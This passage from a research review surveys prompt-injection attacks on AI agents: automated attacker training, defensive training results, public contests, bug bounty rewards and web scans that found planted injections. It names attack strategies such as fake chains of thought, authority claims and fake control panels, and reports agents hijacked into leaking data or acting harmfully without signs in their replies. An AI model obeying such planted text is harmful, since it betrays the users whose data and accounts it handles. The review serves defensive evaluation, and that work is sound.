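where $s$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The attacker can't earn this reward by writing nonsense, because a failed attack gets nothing. A success with a familiar strategy gets almost nothing. Every 25 steps, the procedure adds the successes that the dictionary explained poorly, so a new strategy soon stops counting as new.

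With this reward, the dictionary's score on ChatInject's attacks reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-8B. The attacker also broke more training tasks than either rival, 70.54% on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama-8B, so greater variety didn't make it less successful. Training on its attacks produced the lowest worst-case attack success rate in all four settings. On Qwen3-4B, the rate was 20.0% after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after supervised fine-tuning. On Llama-8B, it was 10.0% and 5.0%.

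PIPETTE also changes how the defender learns. It trains the agent to check, before acting, whether the latest tool output tries to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's request. The training also gives feedback on individual tokens, because a single pass-or-fail score for a long task can't distinguish an agent that obeyed the attacker from one that gave up. It rewards tokens that the model would be more likely to write if told to ignore the injection than if told to obey it. After this training, Qwen3-4B finished 64.95% of clean tasks, up from 61.86%.

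He and colleagues tested the complete system on three models with the two iterative attacks, which succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 task pairs. The largest drop was on gpt-oss-20b, where the genetic search's success rate fell from 92.5% to 10%.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from variety, because PIPETTE's attacker also collected more injections than its rivals and practised on 12 task pairs per training step, while each of them practised on four. An earlier study by the same group, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), isolates the effect somewhat better. The researchers ran RL-Hammer with and without a similar reward for new strategies, and after every 50 steps they trained a fresh defender on the attacks from those steps. ChatInject's success rate against these defenders rose from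 20% to 25% over the run without the reward and fell from 50% to 20% over the run with it. The trend favours variety, but the success rates against the last defenders in the two runs differed by only five percentage points.

The earlier study also found that training on a narrow set of attacks can make a model more resistant to some unseen attacks and more vulnerable to others. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on static attacks and on RL-Hammer's attacks, which clustered on two templates. The average success rate of unseen static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. But for one unseen family of attacks it rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss. When the researchers also taught the model to reason about whether its actions followed from the user's task, the average fell to 4.19%. What the defender learns from each attack may therefore matter as much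 as how varied the attacks are.

PIPETTE's results come from models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and the comparison of RL-Hammer with PISmith used only the two smallest. He and colleagues chose the 40 task pairs because static attacks had already succeeded on them against untrained Qwen3-4B, which let them focus a resource-intensive test on known weak spots. The success rates are therefore likely to be higher than on a random selection. But the attacking model was small too, and a stronger one might have succeeded on more pairs.

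AgentDyn and AgentDojo also share email, calendar, banking and file tools and have some similar malicious goals, so moving from one to the other is only a mild test of overfitting to the task. Nobody has checked the explainability ratings against human judgement. He and colleagues don't claim that lack of variety alone explains the gap between attack success and robustness.

### How widely other attackers search

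AutoPI measures variety differently, using PIAtlas, a fixed list of 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The techniques are roughly what other researchers call strategies, although some, such as switching to another language, are closer to changes in wording. AutoPI writes an injection for every sub-technique and then revises the ones that fail.

In tests on AgentDojo against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques and PIMiner with 22. AutoDojo, which repeatedly rewrites injections, succeeded with 21, as did an attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Climbing the Hill* (2026). Between them, the three attackers other than AutoPI succeeded with 28.

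With equal computing power, Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded in 84.1% of scenarios, compared with 42.9% for AutoPI. But more than 99% of the successes by Yin and colleagues' attacker included a claim of authority. A developer who chose an attacker by its success rate would therefore pick the one that produces a narrower set of training examples.

AutoPI shows the same trade-off within a single system. With 529 attempts per scenario, it broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 techniques when it refined one good opening attack, and 42.9% using 31 techniques when it worked through the list.

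AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it generates attacks from the same list of techniques that its developers use to measure variety. They tried to allow for this by labelling every attacker's injections from the text alone and by comparing equal numbers of successes. With 98 successes each, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. On a measure of variety that doesn't use the list, PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI over the full set of scenarios, but AutoPI led on the scenarios that a standard static attack couldn't break.

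Some gaps in coverage may also be harmless, because the missing techniques may not work. AutoPI never succeeded with 54 of the 132 sub-techniques, but it stopped at the first success in each scenario and may not have tried them. Its developers also did not train a defender on its attacks, so the evidence that wider coverage improves a defence still comes mainly from He and colleagues.

*AutoPI* also cites a result from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon which suggests that a general search can underuse a technique that works. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by an iterative attacker in 60% of scenarios. It held out in only 36% when the testers restricted the attacker to faking turns in the conversation, a technique the unrestricted attacker could also have used.

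### GPT-5.6's results

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6, which it trained on GPT-Red's attacks, look much better than any of these. They come from OpenAI's technical paper and its announcement of GPT-Red.

| Result for GPT-5.6 | Attacks used | Kept out of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of attempts succeeded | GPT-Red's direct injections | The test environments |
| Under 4% of attempts succeeded | New indirect injections by GPT-Red in OpenAI's replica of the public competition | The competition's scenarios |
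| Resisted from just over 50% to 89% | Hard sets of indirect injections | The strongest half of GPT-Red's saved attacks, one dataset from each domain, and all agentic coding tasks |
| Resisted 100% | Human-written attacks from the 2025 competition, replayed | The competition's attacks |

The last figure includes a correction. The grading system recorded one human attack as successful, but a person who checked it found that this was an error.

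These figures can't be used to rank how well GPT-5.6 resists different attackers, because the tests differ. The 0.05% is for direct injection and the 4% for indirect injection. Both are averages over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including weak ones, whereas the hard sets include attacks that OpenAI selected because they had worked well before. OpenAI also says that its tests contain labelling and grading errors, which sometimes make a score of 100% impossible.

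Even among direct injections, the failure rate depends on which attacks are tested. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that used a fake chain of thought, which had nearly always worked on GPT-5.1. That is a large improvement, but the 4.1% failure rate is still about 80 times the 0.05% in OpenAI's announcement.

An attacker with a 4% success rate per attempt would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts. OpenAI gives no final rate per scenario for GPT-5.6 in the text of either document.

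The hard sets are the best evidence against overfitting to the task, because GPT-5.6's resistance rose during training even on datasets it hadn't seen and on agentic coding, a domain OpenAI had left out entirely. They are weaker evidence against overfitting to strategy. OpenAI says it also held out classes of successful attacks, but it describes sorting them by strength, so a strong attack in the test may use the same strategy as weaker ones in the training data. GPT-Red also wrote the attacks behind the 0.05% and 4% figures, so neither figure measures resistance to strategies that GPT-Red never tries.

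Wallace and colleagues also report an experiment that seems to contradict PIPETTE. They trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: an untrained model, an untrained model that could query the defender, and one that learned through self-play. The defender that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

A difference in training may explain the disagreement. In OpenAI's experiment, the defender changed along with the attacker, so a strategy earned no reward once it stopped working. RL-Hammer and PISmith attacked a model that never changed, so they could keep using the same strategy. OpenAI's measure also favours self-play, because five of its six benchmarks for direct injection consist of attacks by OpenAI's own automated attackers.

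### Why replayed human attacks are not a fresh test

GPT-5.6's perfect score on human attacks does not settle whether the defence works against people outside the laboratory. People wrote those attacks in 2025 for earlier models, and couldn't revise them when they failed against GPT-5.6. Even if OpenAI kept all of the attacks out of training, GPT-5.6 had been trained against some of the same strategies, including the fake chain of thought.

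The replay shows that copying those attacks is unlikely to work, which matters because many outsiders may reuse published attacks. It doesn't measure whether someone could succeed by trying something else after seeing GPT-5.6 refuse.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows how large that difference can be. It collected injections aimed at web-browsing agents and tried each one unchanged on seven models. An automated attacker then revised the injections, with up to 64 attempts per task.

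| Model | Original injections, share of tasks | After revision, share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| The other five models | 0.59% to 4.00% | 78.81% to 95.41% |

GPT-5.5 was the most robust of the seven against the original injections, but Sonnet 5 was much more robust than GPT-5.5 against the revised ones. Some of the increase in successful attacks came from having more attempts, and the figures don't separate that from the benefit of revising. The revised attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 81.43% of tasks where the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer, but in 28.52% of those where the agent had to change something in an application.

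The study didn't include GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.5 on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, so the result is a warning about this kind of training as well as about one older model.

### Tests of GPT-5.6 and its successors from outside OpenAI

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in OpenAI's announcement, with malicious goals close to what the user has asked for. For example, if the user asks for a hotel room, the attacker might want the agent to book a different hotel. Single attempts succeeded 0.8% of the time with AgentDojo's fixed goals and 13.7% of the time with nearby goals that made the result incorrect. This rate rose to 32.4% when the attacker had three attempts. A second benchmark gave similar results.

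This looks like overfitting to the task, but GPT-Red's training is probably not the only cause. All seven models in the study did worse on nearby goals. The rate rose from 0.7% to 3.4% for Claude Opus 5 and from 2.2% to 16.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Nearby goals are difficult because the attacker's action resembles the one the user wanted. Even PIPETTE's check on whether an action serves the user's request might allow the wrong hotel.

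When the nearby goal was harmful, only 2.1% of single attempts against Sol succeeded. Sol was therefore much better at avoiding harmful actions than incorrect ones. This would hinder a thief more than a marketer who only wants the agent to choose a different product.

Yin and colleagues tested two other models in the same family, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Their attacker is a 4-billion-parameter model that they trained in stages against increasingly robust targets. On AgentDyn, it succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of test cases against GPT-5.6 Luna and 45.0% against GPT-5.6 Terra. It also succeeded in 47.3% of cases against a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, without further training.

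RL-Hammer and PISmith had no success against Luna or Terra in the same tests. A developer who had used only those two attackers would have concluded that both models were extremely robust. Yin and colleagues' attacker began from the same small model as PISmith, so the difference in their results came from how each attacker learned.

Outsiders may also be able to afford this kind of training. *AutoPI* estimates that a similar run against open models would take at least 78 GPU-hours, or about $156 at $2 per GPU-hour. However, Yin and colleagues trained against commercial models, and query fees would add to that cost.

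These results don't directly contradict OpenAI's. OpenAI's announcement gives figures for Sol, and Luna and Terra may have had less training against GPT-Red. Yin and colleagues also set their targets to medium reasoning, whereas OpenAI tested its models at high. But the results show that low success rates for GPT-Red against one version of GPT-5.6 can't be generalised to the whole family.

Claude Haiku 5.5 held up much better against the same attacker. AutoPI's developers tested the model with AutoPI and three other iterative attackers on 97 AgentDojo scenarios. None broke more than six, even though AutoPI made up to 529 attempts per scenario. A standard static attack had already broken four, so hundreds of further attempts added little. A result like this would support the view that a defence can transfer to unfamiliar attackers, but all four attackers ran on open models with at most 35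 billion parameters, and a stronger model or a skilled person might have found more.

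## What prize competitions and bug bounties show

Organisers of several public contests have paid people to attack AI agents, and developers also buy working attacks through bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay for reported weaknesses. These paid outsiders are the nearest measurable substitute for the varied attackers that a deployed product faces. They develop their own ideas independently of the developer and revise attacks that fail.

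Contestants and bounty hunters mostly work under easier conditions than criminals. They work legally, so failure carries no risk, and contest organisers tell them exactly which action to cause. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which they could also watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. But they can't choose an easier victim or a more convenient goal, as a criminal can. They also work towards whatever the rules reward, which may be the most successes, the first success or the shortest attack. Bounties usually pay only for new attacks, while a criminal can reuse an old one for as long as it works.

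### How often contestants succeed

The largest of these contests ran for about a month in spring 2025. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 and made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break one of its rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Every model failed repeatedly on every forbidden behaviour in the contest. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%.

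At that time an outsider rarely needed to invent a new attack. The researchers replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. One attack per behaviour produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten per behaviour produced nearly all of them on most models.

Copying attacks has since become less useful. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack replayed from a later contest. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports a similar trend for jailbreaks. Testers at 0DIN, a group that tracks jailbreaks, counted 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. They lost access to Fable 5 early, so 11 is a minimum and the real drop may be smaller.

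Dziemian and colleagues ran the later contest, which tested only indirect injection. Its 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts on 13 models; 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. General ability explains little of that gap. Kimi K2 scored nearly the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult science test, but its attack success rate was only 4.8%. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to the model family and how its developer trained it.

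This is good evidence that a laboratory's defensive work can hold up against outside attackers. The contestants came from the same crowd and didn't know which model they were attacking, yet they succeeded 17 times as often against one model as against another. The contest can't show which part of the training made the difference. Anthropic had also tested Opus 4.5 with Gray Swan's Shade, so the model may have been better prepared for a Gray Swan contest than for other tests.

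Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 30 of the 37 scenarios would have produced at least one success, but only 13 did. Contestants didn't spread their attempts evenly across scenarios, but the shortfall is large enough to suggest that some goals were much harder to reach than others. An attacker with one fixed goal might therefore fail hundreds of times, while one who would accept any of several goals could look for the easier ones.

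The success rates are also low because, in most scenarios, an attack counts only if the agent's reply gives no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate. Opus 4.5's reply met the contest's criteria in only about 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. An attacker who doesn't care whether the victim notices afterwards would succeed at these higher rates.

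Attacks also succeeded more often against some kinds of agent than others. The rate was 4.8% for agents that used tools such as email, 3.1% for agents that operated a screen and 2.5% for coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios, built from real transcripts, looked more like developers' safety-training data. If so, the higher rates for other agents are consistent with safety training that overfits to a setting. Uneven effort by the contestants could also explain part of the difference.

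For every model, the number of successes rose almost in a straight line with the number of attempts. The line should have flattened if contestants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses. But it would also stay straight if people kept applying one working template to new scenarios, and some did. One person submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the agent's task as a simulation with a fake control panel, and this family of attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

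### Carrying an attack from one model to another

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model. The success rate was 16% on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, and 45% on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Attacks transferred far better from robust models to weak ones than the other way round. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zou and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the earlier contest. They also found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, so an attack on one version may still work on the next.

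This pattern affects what an outside attack costs. Attackers can practise most cheaply on an open model on their own computer, where nobody can watch their attempts or ban them. But attacks developed on an easy target seldom beat the best-defended products. Attackers have to practise on a more robust target, which often means paying a developer for queries and risking detection. An attack that beats the more robust target will probably work on competitors' products as well.

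A laboratory has a similar problem, because an attacker trained only against an easily beaten model will find attacks that a robust model already resists. Both GPT-Red and the attacker from Yin and colleagues avoided this by training against increasingly robust targets.

The contest results may exaggerate how well attacks transfer between models. Contestants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for another, so some of the attacks in the set had already been used against several models. The 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 are also a small sample, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the contest's successes.

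### People and automated search on the same targets

Nasr and colleagues compared people with automated attackers directly. They collected 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with the methods they thought most likely to work. The defences included extra instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, filters that screen text for injections, and checks meant to be hidden from attackers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

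In their search attack, a language model rewrites promising injections after seeing how the target responded, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The table compares this attack with a standard static one. The percentages are shares of scenarios.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
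| Spotlighting (marks that separate trusted text from the rest) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (a filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (a hidden second run that checks the first) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Testing GPT-5 Mini only with the static attack would have suggested that it needed no defence. Some defences hindered the search. Spotlighting, for example, cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although the researchers expect a larger budget to overcome this. PIGuard gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the most protection, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished fell from 74% to 39%.

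The study also tested MetaSecAlign, a model that Meta trained to resist injection. A static attack had succeeded against it 2% of the time in its developers' tests, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Classifiers became meaningfully robust only when the training generated new attacks against them as they learned. GPT-Red trains its defenders this way, so MetaSecAlign's failure is weak evidence of how GPT-5.6 would do.

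For the human part of the study, more than 500 people competed for $20,000. They knew the user's task and the attacker's goal, but not the name of the model or whether a defence was in place. The researchers compared them with the search attack on 29 scenarios that both had tried. Together the contestants broke all 29, while the search broke 20 (69%). Three people attempted every scenario. The best broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

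The automated attacker was therefore about as good as one very skilled person. The contestants as a group did better than either, because others found a way into every scenario that the best contestant missed.

The number of contestants could explain part of the crowd's lead. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, whereas the search ran once. If every run had an independent 69% chance of breaking each scenario, three runs would break 97% of them. Real runs would break more of the same scenarios because they would share a model and instructions, but Nasr and colleagues also expect repeated runs to help a great deal. They noticed no completely new strategy in the search's output. A fairer test would give the search as many runs as there were contestants, then check which scenarios remained unbroken.

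Automated attackers have also improved since that study came out in October 2025. In OpenAI's replica of a contest, GPT-Red scored 84% and human attacks scored 13%, which suggests that the best automated attackers now outperform most individuals. OpenAI has not compared GPT-Red with a whole crowd starting fresh on the same target.

The success rate per submission in Nasr and colleagues' contest is a poor guide to how well a defence works. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with the Spotlighting defence and 28.8% without it. Spotlighting probably didn't make the model that much more vulnerable. Shorter attacks earned more points, so contestants who found one that worked had good reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it. Some may also have reused an attack from the undefended version of the task.

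At the other extreme, the researchers report a 0.0% attack success rate against GPT-5 in one challenge, both with and without a filter. They also report that contestants beat every challenge, so the successes were presumably too rare to show after rounding.

### What the bounties pay for

A contest ends after a few weeks and uses simulated tasks, while a bug bounty can stay open for years and cover the real product. However, the bounty's rules determine which attacks outsiders have a reason to report.

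In March 2026, OpenAI announced a public Safety Bug Bounty that pays for indirect injection attacks. To qualify, an attack must hijack another person's agent, make it do something harmful or leak private information, and work at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks don't qualify. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

Google apparently pays for a prompt injection only if it leads to harm, and not just for getting its Gemini model to obey planted text. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are all out of scope. But Welle's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty Program with Rewards Up to $30,000* gives two injections as examples of what Google will pay for, one that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that summarises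 and steals someone's email.

Anthropic runs a public bounty for flaws in its infrastructure and code. Its May 2026 policy excludes jailbreaks and other problems with what the model writes, and doesn't mention prompt injection. It does accept reports of ways to bypass the prompt that asks users to approve commands in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An injection that got past that prompt would probably qualify, because the bypass is a flaw in the code.

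Anthropic and OpenAI also pay selected researchers for universal jailbreaks, methods that work across a whole set of forbidden questions. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Anthropic's top reward at $35,000. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak on biology from $25,000 to $50,000.

| Programme | Indirect prompt injection | Top reward |
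|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Covered if it causes harm and works at least half the time | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, biology programme | Not covered | $50,000 |
| Google, AI programme | Covered only through the harm it causes | $20,000 or $30,000, depending on the report |
| Anthropic, public bounty | Not named; model responses excluded | Not stated in the policy |
| Anthropic, jailbreak programme | Not covered | $35,000 |

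These companies offer much more for a universal jailbreak than OpenAI offers for an injection that takes over a customer's agent. They may consider help with biological weapons far more harmful than stolen email. The larger reward gives attackers who can do either a reason to work on jailbreaks. Injections may also depend on other companies' software that an agent connects to. Microsoft has expanded its bounty programme to third-party code, according to SecurityWeek.

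OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has so far paid for few reports. DIGIT reported two rewards within days of its launch, with an average payout of $500. The forum essay later counted six, with a recent average of $250, the programme's minimum. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that the company's ordinary security bounty rewarded 409 flaws in the three years to March 2026.

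The essay's author thinks the count is low most likely because OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust, but also suggests that too few people know about the programme, or that OpenAI interprets the rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it rejects, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The 50% rule may also exclude some attacks that work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models, but others failed.

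Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports on its AI products by the time it launched a bounty programme dedicated to them. According to SecurityWeek, the company paid $17 million for all kinds of flaws in 2025 alone, so AI was still a small part of its bounty spending.

Reports of injection on HackerOne, which runs bounties for many companies, rose 540%, according to SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase*. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* counts 1,121 programmes that cover AI or have received a valid AI report, up 270%. Injection reports therefore grew 6.4-fold while the number of such programmes grew 3.7-fold, so more than half of the growth could reflect more companies asking for reports.

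Anthropic has published a rarer figure, the hours that people spent on attacks. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters that block information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In their first test, Anthropic gave 183 active participants ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten. Anthropic reports that people found one universal jailbreak in its bounty for these first filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes over 1,700 hours of attacks on an improved system. No attack got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

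These results show that a defence can withstand well-motivated people for a long time, but the same may not be true of defences against injection. A filter for weapons chemistry looks for a narrow subject that few users need to discuss, while a filter for injections has to distinguish a malicious request to send a file from a legitimate one. Attackers also had to get answers to every question on the list to succeed, whereas a thief may need just one file.

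### Estimating an attack's cost from its bounty

A bounty is what a buyer offers for an attack, which may be far from what it costs to find one. Someone who cares only about money will look for a weakness if

$$qP>c,$$

where $P$ is the reward, $q$ is the chance of receiving it and $c$ is the cost of the search. Suppose, with invented figures, that a search takes 40 hours and the searcher values an hour at $50, so that $c$ is $2,000. If the chance of receiving the reward is one in two, the reward has to exceed $4,000. If four equally fast people are all about to find the same weakness and only the first report earns anything, each has a one-in-four chance. The reward then has to exceed $8,000, which is more than OpenAI's maximum for an injection.

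When a reward keeps attracting valid reports, the search must cost some people less than the reward pays, or they must have other reasons to take part, such as curiosity, reputation or the hope of a job. A lack of reports is harder to interpret. The weakness may be expensive to find, but it may also fall outside the rules, or the people who find it may have a buyer who pays more.

Contest prizes can be small for the effort they attract. Dziemian and colleagues' prize pool came to less than $5 per successful attack, and Zou and colleagues' to less than $3. Both pools came to about $86 per participant, and participants made several hundred attempts each on average. A criminal couldn't expect to hire skilled people at those rates, since contestants also compete for enjoyment and prestige, and many successes were variations on one idea. For the jailbreak work, Anthropic advertised a top reward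 of $15,000 in August 2024. One such payment for 3,000 hours of searching would come to $5 an hour.

Rewards for jailbreaks have risen. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in May 2025 and later $35,000, and OpenAI has since doubled its own offer. Companies may be paying more because attacks have become harder to find. They may also be more concerned about harm as models become more capable, or want to attract researchers who could work elsewhere.

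Bounties also pay for more reliable attacks than a criminal needs. In the earlier mass-mailing example, an injection with a 4% success rate hijacked 200 agents and could make money, but it falls far short of OpenAI's 50% rule. According to the forum essay, the programme's detailed terms allow for less reliable attacks with serious effects, but the researcher must prove that a success wasn't a fluke.

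A bounty hunter can stop after showing that an attack works, but a thief must also deliver it to victims, avoid detection and turn the access into money.

### New searchers and duplicate finds

Ordinary software bounties have a much longer record. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of payments for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 reports and Mozilla about $570,000 for 190. These reports accounted for 28% of the patched flaws listed in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Outsiders were therefore finding a substantial share of the flaws in products that the companies also tested themselves.

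*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) helps to explain why. In data from public bounties on HackerOne, each person could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one programme, but programmes benefited from attracting more people. The researchers argue that each searcher's mix of skills and habits of thought suits some bugs better than others. A newcomer can therefore find bugs that earlier searchers missed without being any better than they were.

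Bugs still become harder to find as a programme ages. The chance of finding one fell roughly in proportion to $1/t^{0.4}$, where $t$ is the time since launch. When $t$ grew tenfold, the chance fell to about 40% of its earlier level. Many hunters moved on to newer programmes, so a company that wants fresh ideas has to keep recruiting.

The injection contests fit this account. The best contestant in Nasr and colleagues' comparison failed to break a quarter of the scenarios, but other people broke all of those. If injections behave like software bugs, running one automated attacker for longer will find more of them, but like any single searcher, it may keep missing those that a different approach would find. A laboratory could test this by recording, for each successful attack from outside, whether its own automated attacker had already found the same strategy.

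Duplicate reports are a rough measure of that overlap, but bounty rules make them hard to interpret. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw and makes one payment for several flaws with the same underlying cause. In May 2026 it warned that it would probably close many reports about bypassing Claude Code's approval prompt as duplicates, because it was already working on a broader fix.

That warning suggests outsiders were reporting problems in an area where the company was already working, as one would expect if the developer were ahead. But two reports can count as duplicates here even if they describe different flaws, as long as one repair would remove both. Counting by repair makes the overlap look larger than counting by flaw, though it is still sensible for a defender if the repair works. Anthropic's policy gives no number of duplicates, so its overlap can't be compared with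 that in Herr and colleagues' data, where more than one party reported one in eight software flaws.

Dziemian and colleagues found five injection attack templates in their contest that worked across at least three scenarios with only minor changes. Four of these came from one person each, and nine people contributed to the fifth, though the nine may all have known the same published trick. The researchers grouped attacks by similarity of wording, so two people who used the same strategy in different words could appear in separate groups. The share of strategies used by more than one person may therefore be higher than one in five.

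## Prompt injection campaigns observed in the wild

Contest organisers and bounty programmes choose what outside attackers work on. Researchers have searched web pages, emails and criminal forums for existing prompt injections to learn what people attempt when nobody has set them a target.

Most of the published evidence shows that injections exist. Much less of it addresses whether they work, and very little covers losses. An injection found on a live page may never have hijacked a model, and hijacking a model doesn't always lead to a loss of money or data.

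### Two searches of the public web

In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a survey by Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month, for familiar phrases such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches came from articles explaining prompt injection, so they had Gemini judge whether each match looked out of place on its page, then checked the results by hand.

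Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden instructions for an AI assistant to change its tone. Some site owners used injections to promote their businesses. Others wanted to keep AI agents away, and one tried to lure them to a page that streams text forever. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several contained instructions to delete the files on the user's machine. Google thought the destructive ones were unlikely to work. Most seemed to come from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking.

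When the researchers repeated the scan on other snapshots, they found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace the number would triple in a year. But Google gives no counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) processed 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot. They searched for 3,963 phrases and found 27,860 matches. After discarding tutorials, news stories and the like, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts.

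Data from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet addresses directly, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The researchers sorted the injections by apparent purpose, and some had more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems that read the page | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stopping the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
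| Exposing bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

The disruptive injections usually contained requests for random numbers or endless nonsense, which would spoil the page for a scraper, a program that copies web pages in bulk. Another 157 injections contained destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Of the 13 aimed at stealing data, nine targeted the developer's hidden instructions and four targeted other secrets. The list has no category for unauthorised payments.

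Site operators wrote 78.4% of the injections on their own sites, often in HTTP headers, the information a server sends along with a page. Only 1.4% were in comments and similar contributions from users. Many of the people who wrote the injections were defending their own material against AI companies, and they have little in common with a thief who plants text in a stranger's inbox.

The injections were also repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the total. One template, which told the AI to send users to a particular website, appeared 1,262 times on a single host.

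### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections worked. They randomly chose 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in total, and the researchers read every answer.

| Models tested | Runs | Followed the injection | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
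| Small open models | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium open models | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large open models | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed models, such as GPT | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

Overall, the models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when they received the page as plain text, 1.1% as HTML code or a structured snapshot, and 0.2% as the server's complete response. Small models reading plain text had the highest rate, at 8.0%.

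Khodayari and colleagues think the other formats help models resist injections because they preserve signs that the text was hidden from human readers. Plain text removes those signs, so the injection looks like part of the article. But some of the apparent resistance came from errors, which occurred in 20.3% of runs with HTML and 25.8% with complete responses because the pages were too long for some models.

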